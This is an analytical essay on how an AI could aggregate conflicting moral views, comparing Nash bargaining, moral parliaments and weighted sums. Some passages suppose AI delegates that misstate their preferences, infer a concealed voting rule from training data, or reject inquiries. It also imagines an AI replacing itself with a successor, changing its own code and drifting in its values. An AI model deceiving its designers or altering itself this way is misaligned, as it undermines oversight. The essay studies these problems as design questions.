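| Both sides' delegates | 50% | 50% |

This is a game of Chicken. Each side does best as the only liar, and both do worst if both lie.

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) studies voters who divide a budget among projects. It proves that under the Nash product, no single voter can more than double their own utility by lying, even if voters may report any utility function without increasing returns. Under three other rules, the possible gain grows with the number of voters or projects. In almost every simulation, some voter could gain by lying under the Nash product, but never by much.

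The plural view's gain in the running example, from 82 to 95 per cent, fits this pattern. However, the theorem limits only the liar's gain, and the hedonists lose much more than the plural view gains. The theorem also doesn't cover groups of voters who lie together.

Lying is easier when the thing being bargained over can't be divided, such as the Milky Way if several groups each want to control all of it. *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* (2022) shows that any procedure that always maximises the Nash product for indivisible items is "obviously manipulable". An agent can sometimes raise its worst possible result by lying, so it can see that lying is attractive without knowing what the others will report.

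### False claims about the alternative to a deal

Delegates can also overstate how well their side would do without an agreement, which is called the disagreement point. Delegates for views with little weight gain most from this lie, because the disagreement point affects their shares most.

*The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) notes that people can misstate their preferences more easily than their possessions, which others can at least in theory inspect. Similarly, an AI could investigate whether a group could settle half the universe by itself, but would find it harder to test the group's claim about how bad a failure to agree would be. Suppose failure means extinction, and the plural view's supporters actually think an empty universe is no better than one full of utilitronium. By claiming to rate an empty universe halfway between utilitronium and human flourishing, they could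 reduce utilitronium's share of the universe from 50 to 25 per cent. If both sides claimed that failure would give them 60 per cent of their maximum, the AI would find no acceptable deal, even if many existed.

Asking simpler questions doesn't remove the incentive to lie. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) gives an example of Nash bargaining in which agents can say only whether they want each item, and one agent raises its utility from 0.50 to 0.55 by lying.

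### Why voting doesn't solve the problem

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, applies to voting rules that don't use chance, allow at least three possible winners and let voters rank the options in any order. Under any such rule, either one voter always decides the result or someone can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences.

Hendrycks's parliament, for example, has 40 utilitarians, 30 Kantians and 30 virtue ethicists. If the delegates know that the option with the most votes wins, the virtue ethicists should vote dishonestly for the Kantians' future instead of their own. Otherwise the utilitarians will win and cause a catastrophe by replacing humanity.

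The theorem no longer applies if each delegate has one favourite value for h, the share that should become utilitronium, and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. If the AI then asks each delegate to name a share and picks the middle answer, nobody gains by lying. But with 60 linear plural delegates and 40 hedonists, the middle answer is h = 0, so the majority gets everything.

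Allowing lotteries helps, but similar restrictions remain. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies Gibbard's 1978 extension of the theorem to an AI that learns from several people. According to that extension, a procedure that never gives anyone a reason to lie must be a random mixture of two very limited kinds of procedure. One kind allows only two possible outcomes, and the other lets a single person choose from a fixed menu of lotteries.

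The random dictator rule belongs to this family. Any delegate's ballot might decide everything, so each should name their true favourite. But in the parliament of 40 hedonists and 60 plural delegates, the rule can't select the mixture that both parties prefer to the lottery, because the mixture is nobody's favourite.

Proportional chances voting lets delegates bargain before the vote, which makes the mixture possible again but also gives them reasons to lie. The plural delegates could claim to need 59 per cent of the universe even if they would accept less. The hedonists might settle for the remaining 41 per cent, because they expect only 40 per cent from the lottery.

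The same conflict arises in budgeting. Aziz and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem that any rule that never rewards lying and never leaves room to make someone better off without making anyone else worse off will sometimes leave a voter with nothing.

### Stipulating honesty and ignorance

Newberry and Ord mention the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in a footnote and reply that they could avoid it by stipulating that delegates don't misrepresent their preferences, just as they already stipulate that delegates don't know the real voting rule.

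Assuming that delegates are honest is reasonable for one person thinking about their own moral uncertainty. When Kira imagines what the Animal Welfare delegates want for dinner, they have no private information to hide from her, though she might still exaggerate a theory's demands herself because she wants the pork pie. But the assumption doesn't help an AI whose delegates are people, or models that pursue goals of their own, because those delegates may still misstate what they want.

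It would also be hard to keep the delegates ignorant of the voting rule. Bostrom has published the trick, as have Newberry and Ord, so a model's training data might include it. Even if the data didn't, the model might wonder whether anyone would really decide the fate of the universe by lottery. Repeated votes would give it more evidence, since in a real lottery an option with 60 per cent of the votes would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of winning ten times in a row. Experiments would be needed to show how easily a capable model could infer the rule.

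Mild suspicion wouldn't ruin every deal. Suppose the 60 plural delegates assign probability r to the option with the most votes winning. Without a deal, they expect 0.6 + 0.4r of their maximum, so they would still accept a mixture worth 0.95 unless r exceeded 0.875. There is less room for a deal between two linear views, since at r = 0.5 the plural delegates would demand 80 per cent of the universe.

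The outcome could be worse if only one party discovered the rule. If the utilitarians in Hendrycks's parliament were that party, they could refuse every compromise and wait for their opponents to split the vote.

A discussion on LessWrong describes a dilemma over what delegates should believe about how the vote is decided. A majority has no reason to bargain if it knows that the most votes will win, but delegates who expect a lottery have no reason to unite against an option that almost all of them consider terrible. If ten theories have 9 per cent of the delegates each, and those delegates split their votes between similar human futures, as the Kantians and virtue ethicists might, utilitronium could win with the remaining 10 per cent.

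The obvious fixes either change what the delegates know or add another deception, and a capable delegate could discover either. In the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one contributor suggests eliminating options one at a time, with delegates who forget the earlier rounds. The contributor admits that this may have its own weaknesses but says the delegates wouldn't know how to exploit them. Another suggests putting fake bills on the agenda so that a minority has something to trade, and calls the idea "quite ugly".

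### Learning values from evidence

Instead of asking delegates what they want, an AI could infer it from what people do, but people who know it is watching can change how they act. Fickinger and colleagues study an AI that watches several people work, infers their preferences and then acts to maximise their total reward. Someone can influence it by acting as if they like or dislike something more than they do. The paper gives an efficient method for calculating the most misleading behaviour, so we can't rely much on such deception being hard to plan.

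One remedy is to learn what people want from choices that matter to them apart from any effect on the AI. If those direct consequences are important enough, no one gains by lying. Smaller consequences help too. In an example with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences open to manipulation falls from a third to a ninth when voters care as much about the direct consequences of their choice as about the group's decision.

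Inferring delegates' preferences from their behaviour would work poorly for dividing the universe. Someone who hopes to influence how billions of galaxies are used has so much to gain that they might behave misleadingly for decades. Even honest behaviour might not reveal enough. The logarithmic plural view's utility function is almost exactly a straight line for shares far below a millionth of the universe, which includes everything anyone has ever owned, so no purchase or donation could show whether its supporters would still want more after receiving a billion galaxies.

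### Delegates who can't lie

A contributor to the *Polymath-style attack* thread doubts that clever delegates inside a superintelligent AI would lead it to better decisions, since they might find unexpected strategies. The contributor suggests using a fixed algorithm to determine which deals each delegate accepts. Such delegates couldn't decide to lie, but they might miss a hybrid good that a more inventive negotiator would find.

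The algorithm still needs a description of each value system's preferences. An AI weighing moral theories can work this out from the theories themselves. But if it represents living people, their own descriptions matter, and supporters of the plural view would have the same reason as their delegates to claim that their view is linear.

### Payments, budgets and fixed shares

Another approach is to make false reports expensive. An earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), describes payment schemes that make each participant pay for the harm their strategic behaviour does to others. One way to do this is to charge for a report's whole effect on everyone else, so the AI doesn't have to work out which reports are false. But if the AI is dividing everything there is, the parties can pay only with the resources they are bargaining over. Giving one side's payment to the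 other could also tempt the recipient to misreport for a larger payment.

Contributors to the thread discuss giving every theory the same total amount of preference to spread across the issues, which requires no payments. Exaggerating on one issue then leaves a delegate with less influence on the rest, which discourages delegates from calling everything vital. They can still be dishonest, because a delegate who expects others to win an issue can put no influence into it and save that influence for another. The limit also has no effect when there is only one issue.

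Kaczmarek and colleagues propose giving each theory an initial share of the resources equal to its credence, which removes the reward for seeming insatiable. With equal credences, the plural view gets half of the universe whether its value is linear, logarithmic or satiable, so its delegates don't need to claim anything to get it. They could still lie in later trades, for example by understating what a hybrid is worth to them. They would also have got half by lying under Nash bargaining, so the proposal leaves the hedonists no better off than that lie would have.

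## One large bargain or many small ones, and when to strike it

The same value systems can reach very different deals depending on whether they settle questions together or one at a time. Suppose the universe consists of a hundred equal regions, and the Milky Way's region supplies 95 per cent of what the plural view wants. If the plural and hedonist views have equal weight and bargain over each region separately, they split every region, and each gets half of its maximum. If they bargain over all the regions at once, the plural view takes the Milky Way's region and gets 95 per cent of its maximum, while the hedonist view takes the other 99 regions and gets 99 per cent of its maximum.

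### Two choices, two coin tosses

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show the effect with an example called "Two binary choices". Jenny must either kill one person or let two others die. She must also give $1 million either to local homeless people or to work on reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. On a total utilitarian theory, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and the extinction work is much better than helping the homeless. On a common-sense theory, helping the homeless is slightly better, and killing is much worse. The table gives the utilitarian value first and the common-sense value second:

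| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Give to extinction work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Give to the homeless | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, the Nash bargaining solution is to toss a fair coin for each. The stakes make no difference, because they show up only when the two choices are compared. The two tosses have an expected value of 0 under each theory. They also carry a one in four chance that Jenny kills someone and gives the money to the homeless, which has a value of −9 under both theories.

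If Jenny treats the two decisions as one choice, letting two die and funding the extinction work is worth 9 on both theories. Measured from a disagreement point of −10 for each, the product of the gains is 19 × 19 = 361, compared with 10 × 10 = 100 for the two coin tosses. This option goes against each theory only where that theory has little to lose. Bargaining selects the same option for any credence in the utilitarian theory from 5 to 95 per cent, so a theory that Jenny thinks is 95 per cent likely to be wrong can determine where the whole million goes.

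Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a defect of Nash bargaining. Nobody can consider all their future choices as a single problem, so a usable theory has to give roughly the right answer when applied to smaller problems. There are many ways to divide those choices into smaller problems, and none is obviously right, so the answer shouldn't depend on the division as much as Jenny's does.

MEC avoids this if both theories treat the two issues as separable. On the table's scale, letting two die beats killing one by 9, and the extinction work beats helping the homeless by 9, whether Jenny evaluates the two choices separately or together. But she has to use the same scale for both. If she reset it for each choice so that the gap between the options was equally large on both theories, each choice would be a tie. Newberry and Ord mention that MEC faces a similar choice between narrow and broad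 ways of setting the scale.

### Votes that leave everyone worse off

A parliament that votes on one motion at a time can reach a result that every theory considers worse than an available alternative. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates, and each theory favours one of three motions. A theory gains 10 if its own motion passes, and 1 for each of the other two that fails. Two-thirds of the delegates oppose each motion, so all three fail and each theory gains 2. If all three had passed, each theory would have gained 10.

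Newberry and Ord say this problem arises because the parliament avoids fanaticism by ignoring the stakes when it assigns seats. A parliament that meets for one decision can't show whether a theory should give up a trivial vote now to win a vital one later. Bundling decisions reduces the problem, but larger bundles make the result harder to work out.

Delegates could instead bargain over the decisions they expect to face later. In *value uncertainty and the singleton scenario*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2010) imagines someone who puts 99 per cent probability on value growing with the logarithm of resources and 1 per cent on it growing with their square root. One project slightly raises the chance of a singleton, a single power that controls everything. The other would make the person a million times richer if no singleton arises. The first project has the higher value when the two views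 are weighted by probability, because the square root of a universe's resources is enormous. A parliament that votes once would choose the second by 99 votes to 1.

Ord replied in the comments that he would rather let the delegates bargain over future situations too, or over all conceivable ones. The lone delegate could then offer to give way in most later votes in order to win this one. Dai answered that a theory with a credence of one in ten billion would have too little to offer, although the weighted sum would still follow it. That seems right, and it should reassure people who worry about fanaticism. A larger agenda lets a minority concentrate its influence on what it cares about most, but doesn't increase its total influence.

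Some views do better with many small bargains. With equal weights, the logarithmic plural view got about 8 per cent of the universe from a single bargain. If it bargained over each galaxy separately, its utility function would be almost linear within each one, so it would get half of every galaxy and therefore half of the universe. Its delegates would want separate bargains and the hedonists would want a single one, so the choice of scale partly determines which view does better.

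### Could an AI settle everything at once?

A superintelligent AI could consider far more combinations than Jenny can. Forethought expects advanced AI to provide vast numbers of delegates who have plenty of time to look for deals, and perhaps unbreakable contracts. But three hundred yes-or-no choices can be combined in about 10^90 ways, so the AI would still need a shortcut.

There is one for choices that don't affect each other. The plan that wins under Nash bargaining also has the highest weighted sum, if the AI multiplies each view's utility by

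weight / gain over the disagreement point.

An AI that had estimated each view's total gain could calculate these multipliers once and then settle small choices by addition. In Jenny's case both gains are 19, so the multipliers are equal and simple addition gives the right answer to each choice. This partly answers Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection, though a bad estimate of the gains would distort every later decision. The method also doesn't help to divide interchangeable galaxies between two linear views, because with these multipliers every galaxy is a tie.

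The AI would still need probabilities for every situation the bargain covers. Suppose the reachable universe is equally likely to contain one unit of resources or a thousand. Hedonists care about the amount of utilitronium, while pluralists care only about their share of whatever exists. If the two views have equal weight and neither gets anything without a deal, the Nash solution is a bet in which hedonists get everything if the universe is large and pluralists get everything if it is small. Hedonists can then expect 99.9 per cent of their maximum, and pluralists 50 per cent of theirs, which is what they would get from an even split.

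If the universe then turns out to be small, the hedonists get nothing, even if everyone now agrees that a large universe was never likely. Holding the delegates instead to the deal they would have made with their current knowledge would cancel every bet once its result is known, because delegates who knew the size of the universe would have split it. It would also take away half of the hedonists' winnings if the universe turned out to be large.

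A bargain over everything also needs a fixed list of parties, but new minds may come into existence after the deal, or someone may think of a new moral theory. The deal could reserve resources for these latecomers, but that means guessing how much weight they will have. Reopening the deal for them makes promises hard to rely on. For example, if Jenny spares the one person today and her theories bargain afresh tomorrow, the common-sense theory can demand a coin toss for the money it had agreed to give up.

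### Bargaining before or after people get rich

The result also depends on when the parties bargain. Forethought observes that people bargaining today might get most of what they want from goods that satisfy them quickly, while very rich people might have only their linear wants left to bargain over.

The earlier model of a partly linear plural view shows how much this could matter. Suppose the two views have equal weight, and the plural view gets four-fifths of its value from the first hundredth of the universe and the remaining fifth in proportion to its share of the universe.

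| When they bargain | Utilitronium | Hedonist view's value | Plural view's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plural side owns anything | 99% | 99% | 80% |
| After it has acquired its hundredth | 49.5% | 49.5% | 90% |

Each side's values are the same in both rows. In the second row, the plural side keeps its hundredth with or without a deal, so it has only its linear wants left to bargain for, and it gets half of the remainder.

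The early bargain comes closer to satisfying both sides, but people with plural values would do better to wait if they expected to get rich anyway. In that case, they would count the hundredth as theirs already and ask for the later terms now. The early terms are therefore available only if these people would stay poor without a deal, or don't realise they would get rich.

An early bargain would also lock in values that people have barely examined. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. People today have gone about ten metres, and many have no opinion on questions that a bargain over the universe would have to settle. AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years.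 Forethought suspects that most people wouldn't want to be bound by the results, and that many would find their reflective selves alien.

Fixing the parties' shares early and deciding later how to use them would not resolve the question of timing. The hedonists give up little in the early bargain only because the plural side gives up nearly everything for good. If the plural side's supporters could ask for more after reflecting, the hedonists would have to keep resources in reserve for them, and their concessions would grow towards those of the later bargain.

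Waiting is also risky. If a few people seize power in the meantime, most value systems may have no one to bargain for them. Even without a seizure, Forethought notes that patient groups may come to own more because they save more. A group with one per cent of the world's wealth would own half of it after about 460 years if its wealth grew by one per cent a year relative to everyone else's. Patient people don't necessarily have good values, since someone who wants shrines to themselves may be as willing to wait as an altruist.

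### Why delegates won't pay to learn who is right

A person who is unsure about morality has good reason to investigate before making an irreversible decision, but a commenter on Wei Dai's post argues that a moral parliament has no such reason. The commenter imagines a button that reveals new moral evidence and so gives some delegates more votes and others fewer. If the delegates share the person's beliefs, none can expect to gain votes by pressing it.

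The argument rests on a rule of probability, that someone's present credence must equal the average of the credences they expect to have after seeing the evidence. Suppose the hedonist view has a weight of 0.4, and an inquiry is equally likely to raise this to 0.7 or lower it to 0.1. The average is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4.

If both views are linear and each gets a share equal to its weight, neither view's delegates expect to gain from the inquiry. If the inquiry uses up one per cent of the universe, the delegates on both sides expect to lose, so they unanimously reject it.

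The inquiry is very valuable under MEC. With a = b = 1 and no inquiry, the plural view gets everything and the expected value is 0.6. After the inquiry, the AI follows whichever view has become more credible, with credence 0.7 or 0.9, so the expected value is 0.8. The inquiry would therefore be worth giving up as much as a quarter of the universe.

Delegates may even object to an inquiry that uses no resources. Suppose the hedonist view and the logarithmic plural view each have a weight of 0.5, and an inquiry would raise one to 0.9 and reduce the other to 0.1, with each view equally likely to gain. The plural view's expected value would fall slightly, from 82 to 81 per cent of its maximum, and the hedonist view's from 92 to 79. Delegates for both views would vote to ban the inquiry or ignore its findings.

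The commenters on Dai's post suggest that each delegate make predictions assuming its own theory is true. In the example with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, a hedonist delegate would then expect the inquiry to raise its weight to 0.625, and a plural delegate would expect its own to rise to 0.75. Both would be willing to spend up to a fifth of the universe on the inquiry. Someone objects that this sounds like deciding the conclusion in advance. The reply is that delegates only disagree beforehand about what the inquiry will find, and don't reinterpret the findings afterwards to suit themselves.

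However, people who disagree about what will happen have a reason to bet on it. The hedonist delegates think there is an 87.5 per cent chance that the inquiry will support them, while the plural delegates think the chance is 25 per cent. If they bargain before the inquiry, the Nash solution gives the whole universe to whichever view the evidence favours. The AI would estimate a 50 per cent chance that this leads to nothing but utilitronium. The remedy makes the delegates value information, but in this case it also removes the compromise.

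Designers could require the AI to investigate before the delegates meet. This seems better for a single person's moral uncertainty, because the person wants to be right and the delegates are only a way of weighing theories. The right approach is less clear when the parties are living people with fixed aims, since someone who wants shrines to themselves isn't looking for evidence about whether shrines are good. But Forethought distinguishes people who want particular things from people who want whatever is best, even if it turns out to be something they don't now favour. A delegate for someone of the second kind would bargain for moral evidence and change sides if the evidence went against its position. Forethought doubts that many people are like this.

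### Deals that have to survive a successor

A bargain meant to last for billions of years must also hold after the AI that struck it is replaced. A majority could build a successor without the minority, a problem that participants in the Boston workshops called "ensemble stability".

Such a successor is almost the same as a majority that promises to vote together forever. The difference is in how many lottery draws the delegates believe will take place. If 40 hedonist delegates expect a separate draw for each of a thousand motions, they expect to win about 400 of them. A vote on a successor that serves only one side replaces all those draws with a single one, which delegates for a view that needs only a little would have good reason to fear.

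Nash bargaining gives more protection than voting if the disagreement point is to keep the present AI. Suppose the hedonist view has a weight of 0.4, both views value resources linearly, and a successor could use twice as many resources. As fractions of what the successor could achieve, the present AI gives the hedonists 0.2 and the plural view 0.3. The successor adds 0.5, which the two views divide by weight, ending with 0.4 and 0.6. The plural side can't use its majority to take more, and the hedonists can't get more than their share by blocking the improvement.

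This works only if the AI recognises that it is building a successor. It might instead rewrite part of its own code, train an assistant or hand the work over to an outside system. Small errors could also add up. If each generation of AI lost one per cent of the weight the previous one gave to hedonism, a weight of 40 per cent would shrink to about 24 per cent after fifty generations.

The designers could forbid any change in the weights, but then no moral discovery could alter them. They could instead allow changes only in response to evidence, but then someone would have to judge what counts as evidence, and a majority that controlled this judgement could gradually push the minority out.

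## Weighted sums and other rules on the same example

A weighted sum can also produce a mixed universe. Suppose the hedonist view is linear, the plural view is logarithmic, both have equal weight, and both utilities are scaled from 0 to 1. Nash bargaining gives the plural view about 8 per cent of the universe, and a weighted sum gives it about 7 per cent. The two rules diverge when both views are linear, or when someone decides that pleasure counts a thousand times more than anything the plural view values.

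### The rules side by side

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky published a rival to Nash's rule in 1975. Their rule picks the efficient deal that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain from any acceptable deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that the rule replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity, which roughly means that a party never loses when its opportunities improve. Suppose physics ruled out turning more than 60 per cent of the universe into utilitronium. Two linear views of equal weight would still split the universe evenly under Nash's rule. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the hedonists would get 37.5 per cent of the universe and the plural view 62.5 per cent, so each would get 62.5 per cent of its maximum.

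The weighted sum needs a common scale for the two views' utilities, unlike the bargaining rules, so the table shows it on three different scales. One sets each view's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Another gives both views' utilities the same variance across all the ways of dividing the universe. The third uses the 0-to-1 scale but multiplies the hedonist view's utilities by 1,000. The last row is the Moral Marketplace of Kaczmarek and colleagues, in which each view owns a share equal to its weight and may trade. Both views have equal weight throughout, and both bargaining rules use a disagreement point of zero.

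| Rule | Plural view's share if linear | If logarithmic | If satiable at 1% | If linear, with a hybrid worth 0.7 to each view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, utilities from 0 to 1 | Any share (a tie) | 7% | 1% | All hybrid |
| Sum, equal variance | Any share (a tie) | 29% | 1% | All hybrid |
| Sum, hedonist stakes × 1,000 | 0% | 0.007% | 0% | All utilitronium |
| Nash | 50% | 8% | 1% | All hybrid |
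| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% | 14% | Just under 1% | All hybrid |
| Initial shares plus trade | 50% | 50% | 1% to 50% | All hybrid |

If the hedonist view's weight rises to 51 per cent, the ties break and the first two sums give a linear plural view nothing. Nash's rule takes away one percentage point. (The basic Kalai–Smorodinsky rule has no weights, so it stays at half.)

The compromise comes mostly from the logarithmic shape of the plural view's values. The plural view gets 81 per cent of its maximum utility under the 0-to-1 sum, 82 under Nash and 86 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, while the hedonist view gets 93, 92 and 86. Even if the sum counts the hedonist stakes a thousand times as much, the plural view gets seven million of Bostrom's hundred billion galaxies, which give it about 31 per cent of its maximum utility. It gets nothing only if the hedonist stakes count more than about 72,000 times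 as much.

The sum resembles Nash bargaining less when the weights are unequal. With 90 per cent of the weight, the logarithmic view gets 65 per cent of the universe under the 0-to-1 sum but only 41 per cent under Nash. With 10 per cent of the weight, it gets 0.8 per cent under the sum and 1.2 per cent under Nash. The minority side gets more under Nash in both cases because Nash's rule, unlike the sum, penalises outcomes that push either side's gain towards zero.

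### Choosing the scale

Newberry and Ord describe MEC, the weighted sum applied to moral theories, as a parliament in which delegates score every option and the highest total wins, with no deals or tactical voting. Choosing a scale then means choosing which scores the delegates may use. The 0-to-1 version, also called range normalisation, goes back to the philosopher Ted Lockhart, who defended it as fair competition between theories.

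MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept the aim, which they call "equal say", but argue that Lockhart's rule doesn't achieve it. They imagine Sophie, who has 99 per cent credence in a utilitarian theory and 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The utilitarian theory's scale runs from forcing ten billion people to live in agony to saving ten billion lives. A murderer is at the door, and Sophie could save her family by lying. If both theories' scales have the same length, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. So under Lockhart's rule, Sophie shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001 per cent.

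The absolutist theory puts nearly every option at one end of its scale or the other, while the utilitarian theory puts most of them close together in the middle. Equalising the variance corrects for this by shrinking the absolutist scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give two arguments for measuring a theory's influence by its variance. The first is that a theory that rates all options equally has no influence, and the distance between a theory's ratings and such uniform ratings equals the standard deviation of its ratings, which is the square root of the variance. The second concerns someone who doesn't yet know how their credence will be divided among theories. A tiny increase in credence in any theory should then improve the decision by the same amount on that theory's own measure, and only equal variance achieves this.

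In the running example, equal variance gives the logarithmic view 29 per cent of the universe, compared with 7 per cent under equal range. Nearly every division gives that view more than 80 per cent of its maximum utility, so its utilities vary little, and equalising variance scales them up until they count as much as the hedonist's.

But the 29 per cent depends on how we count the options. We assumed that shares between 10 and 20 per cent make up as much of the list as shares between 80 and 90 per cent. If the list instead gave equal room to each order of magnitude, from a millionth of the universe up to all of it, the figure would fall from 29 to about 4.5 per cent. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord acknowledge that variance makes sense only with some measure over the options, and they discuss the objection that their method is very sensitive to which measure is used.

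Matching the theories at a point where they seem to agree also biases the result. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord compare total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism. If the two are matched to agree on the stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism outweighs average utilitarianism in almost every real decision about population, because the real world contains billions of people. Average utilitarianism outweighs total utilitarianism if they are matched in a world of 10^100 people instead.

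An AI also can't solve this problem by averaging over the possible scales. Suppose it thinks the hedonist stakes are equally likely to count 1,000 times more than the plural stakes or 1,000 times less. On average, hedonism counts about 500 times more if the AI holds the plural view's unit fixed, but the plural view counts about 500 times more if it holds the hedonist unit fixed. If both views are linear and have equal weight, the choice of unit therefore determines which view gets all the universe's resources.

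### Fanaticism in the unscaled sum

Some philosophers think there is a true common scale, and that a theory with enormous stakes on that scale should have enormous influence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show where this can lead with the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, more than a billion for every human. That number more than offsets her tiny credence that they are sentient, so she devotes almost all her time and money to helping them, even though she is nearly certain that this is worthless.

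Suppose the hedonist view has a credence of one in a million and both views are linear. The unscaled sum gives it the whole universe if its stakes are more than about a million times higher. The 0-to-1 sum gives it nothing. Nash bargaining from a disagreement point of zero gives it a millionth, or 100,000 galaxies. (A worse disagreement point can make Nash bargaining fanatical too.)

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord don't think fanaticism defeats MEC. They discuss Doug, who could save ten lives by lying and has 1 per cent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely worse than letting people die. MEC therefore seems to tell him not to lie. But the infinite gap could also mean that, on the absolutist theory, lying is about as serious as utilitarians think saving a life is, and lives matter infinitesimally. If Doug gives this second reading even a ninety-ninth of the credence he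 gives absolutism, MEC tells him to lie. This reply stops absolutism from deciding the case, but only by letting another small credence with infinite stakes decide it.

Capping how much any theory can value an outcome would also prevent fanaticism. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that a cap makes the value of a decision depend oddly on facts about the past, and leads to bizarre advice when someone is close to the cap.

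Influence from small credences may not always be a fault. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention someone almost certain of consequentialism who still refuses to kill one person for a somewhat greater good, because of a lingering doubt. Many people would admire that. They would probably feel differently if the same doubt meant giving up a hundred billion galaxies, but it is hard to state a principle that separates the two cases.

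### What straight lines miss

Newberry and Ord also use their graph, on which options with equal totals under MEC lie on a straight line, to argue against MEC without relying on tiny credences. Suppose each of two options is excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on the other, while a third, moderate option is terrible on neither. The moderate option might seem better than both extremes, but if it falls below the line joining them, MEC won't choose it under any credences or common scale. If it is slightly above that line, MEC will choose it only under a narrow range of credences and scales.

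Suppose each extreme is worth 1 to the view that favors it and 0 to the other, while the moderate option is worth 0.4 to both. With equal weights, the moderate option's sum is 0.8 and each extreme's is 1, so the weighted sum rejects the moderate option. If these three are the only options, Nash's rule picks the moderate one, because its product is 0.16 and the others' are zero. But a coin toss between the extremes is worth 0.5 to each view, so both prefer it to the moderate option, and its product is 0.25. Since Nash's rule assumes that such lotteries are available, it rejects the moderate option too.

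This weakens the argument considerably, because an option below the line counts as a good compromise only to someone who objects to the gamble for reasons that neither view shares.

The sum can pick an option above the line, such as the 0.7 hybrid. On the 0-to-1 scale, the sum and Nash bargaining both pick the hybrid when the hedonist weight is between 30 and 70 per cent. If the hedonist stakes count 120 times more, Nash's range stays the same, but the sum picks the hybrid only when the hedonist weight is between about 0.4 and 1.9 per cent. The narrow range that Newberry and Ord complain of therefore results largely from the choice of scale.

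Weighted sums and Nash bargaining give somewhat different results whatever scale is used for the utilities. With a hedonist weight of 0.8, the weighted sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 turns everything into utilitronium, while Nash bargaining devotes two-thirds of the universe to the hybrid, which gives the plural view 47 per cent of its maximum.

### Giving each view its own share

Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the intuition that resources should be divided in proportion to credence. Their donor, Jane, has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory that reverses the ratio. If she spends d per cent of her fortune on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens, and both theories share a scale, the expected value is 260 + 0.8d. Under MEC she should therefore give everything to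 deworming, whereas under their theory she should split the money 60–40.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022), an early version of the same proposal, uses a case with more lopsided stakes. Someone has 60 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, which favours preventing human extinction, and 40 per cent in the view that only making existing people happy matters, which favours fighting poverty. On total utilitarianism, preventing extinction is hundreds of times more cost-effective than fighting poverty. Under MEC, all the money would go to preventing extinction even if the person had only 1 per cent credence in total utilitarianism. Plant would split the money 60–40, or 1–99 in the 1 per cent case. He also likes how splitting by credence handles demanding theories. Someone with 10 per cent credence that the rich must give away most of what they have would give roughly 10 per cent, instead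 of nearly everything or nothing extra.

Defenders of MEC reply that people should treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, and that nobody splits a bet between two horses in proportion to their chances if one has the better expected return. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that gambling outcomes can all be measured in money, while moral theories may have no common scale. They also think that a person torn between theories should look for the best compromise rather than the best gamble. They conclude only that the analogy is weaker than it looks.

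They say Jane's case favours a split because the two charities neither help nor hinder each other, and because the decision is important on both theories compared with others she will face. The logarithmic plural view doesn't fit the second condition well, because on that view the first few per cent of the universe it receives matter a lot and the rest matters very little. Compared with Nash bargaining, a proportional split takes away far more of what the hedonists want than it gives the other side, though it looks fair when measured in galaxies.

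### Utility diversification

Designers could also build a compromise into an AI's goal instead of having it negotiate. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) suggests this for designers who can't agree on how to define what an AI should value, or aren't confident in any one definition. They could combine the leading candidates in a single utility function. If human values need few resources and the AI controls an astronomical amount, giving those values some weight matters more than keeping everything else out. The designers should exclude anything evil, but a harmless addition would at worst dilute the result.

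His formula for adding a limited value U₂ to a possibly unlimited one U₁ is, apart from a tiny term that matters mainly when U₁ is zero,

U = U₁(1 + γU₂),

where γ sets how much the second value matters. This applies when U₁ isn't negative. Let U₁ be the hedonist view's utility and U₂ the plural view's, with γ = 0.1. A plural view that is satiable at 1 per cent gets its full hundredth. The logarithmic view gets about 0.7 per cent of the universe and 64 per cent of its maximum utility. A linear plural view gets nothing.

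When the outcome is certain, the formula is equivalent to a Nash product. Since 1 + γU₂ equals γ(U₂ + 1/γ), the AI multiplies the hedonist view's utility by the plural view's gain over a disagreement point of −1/γ. With γ = 0.1, the plural view is treated as if failing to agree would give it −10, while its best outcome would give it 1. Raising γ improves its position, and if γ is very large the result approaches ordinary Nash bargaining with a disagreement point of zero.

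Bostrom thinks the case for diversification is weaker for values on which more is always better, such as hedonistic utilitarianism. He still thinks it has some force, partly because one structure may serve two values. In his example, an AI is supposed to fill the world with duck-like things, but nobody is sure whether that means things that walk like a duck or things that quack like one. If the AI chooses a meaning at random, it risks creating a world of no value. If it values both, it might design something that does both fairly well.

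### Can a coherent AI keep bargaining?

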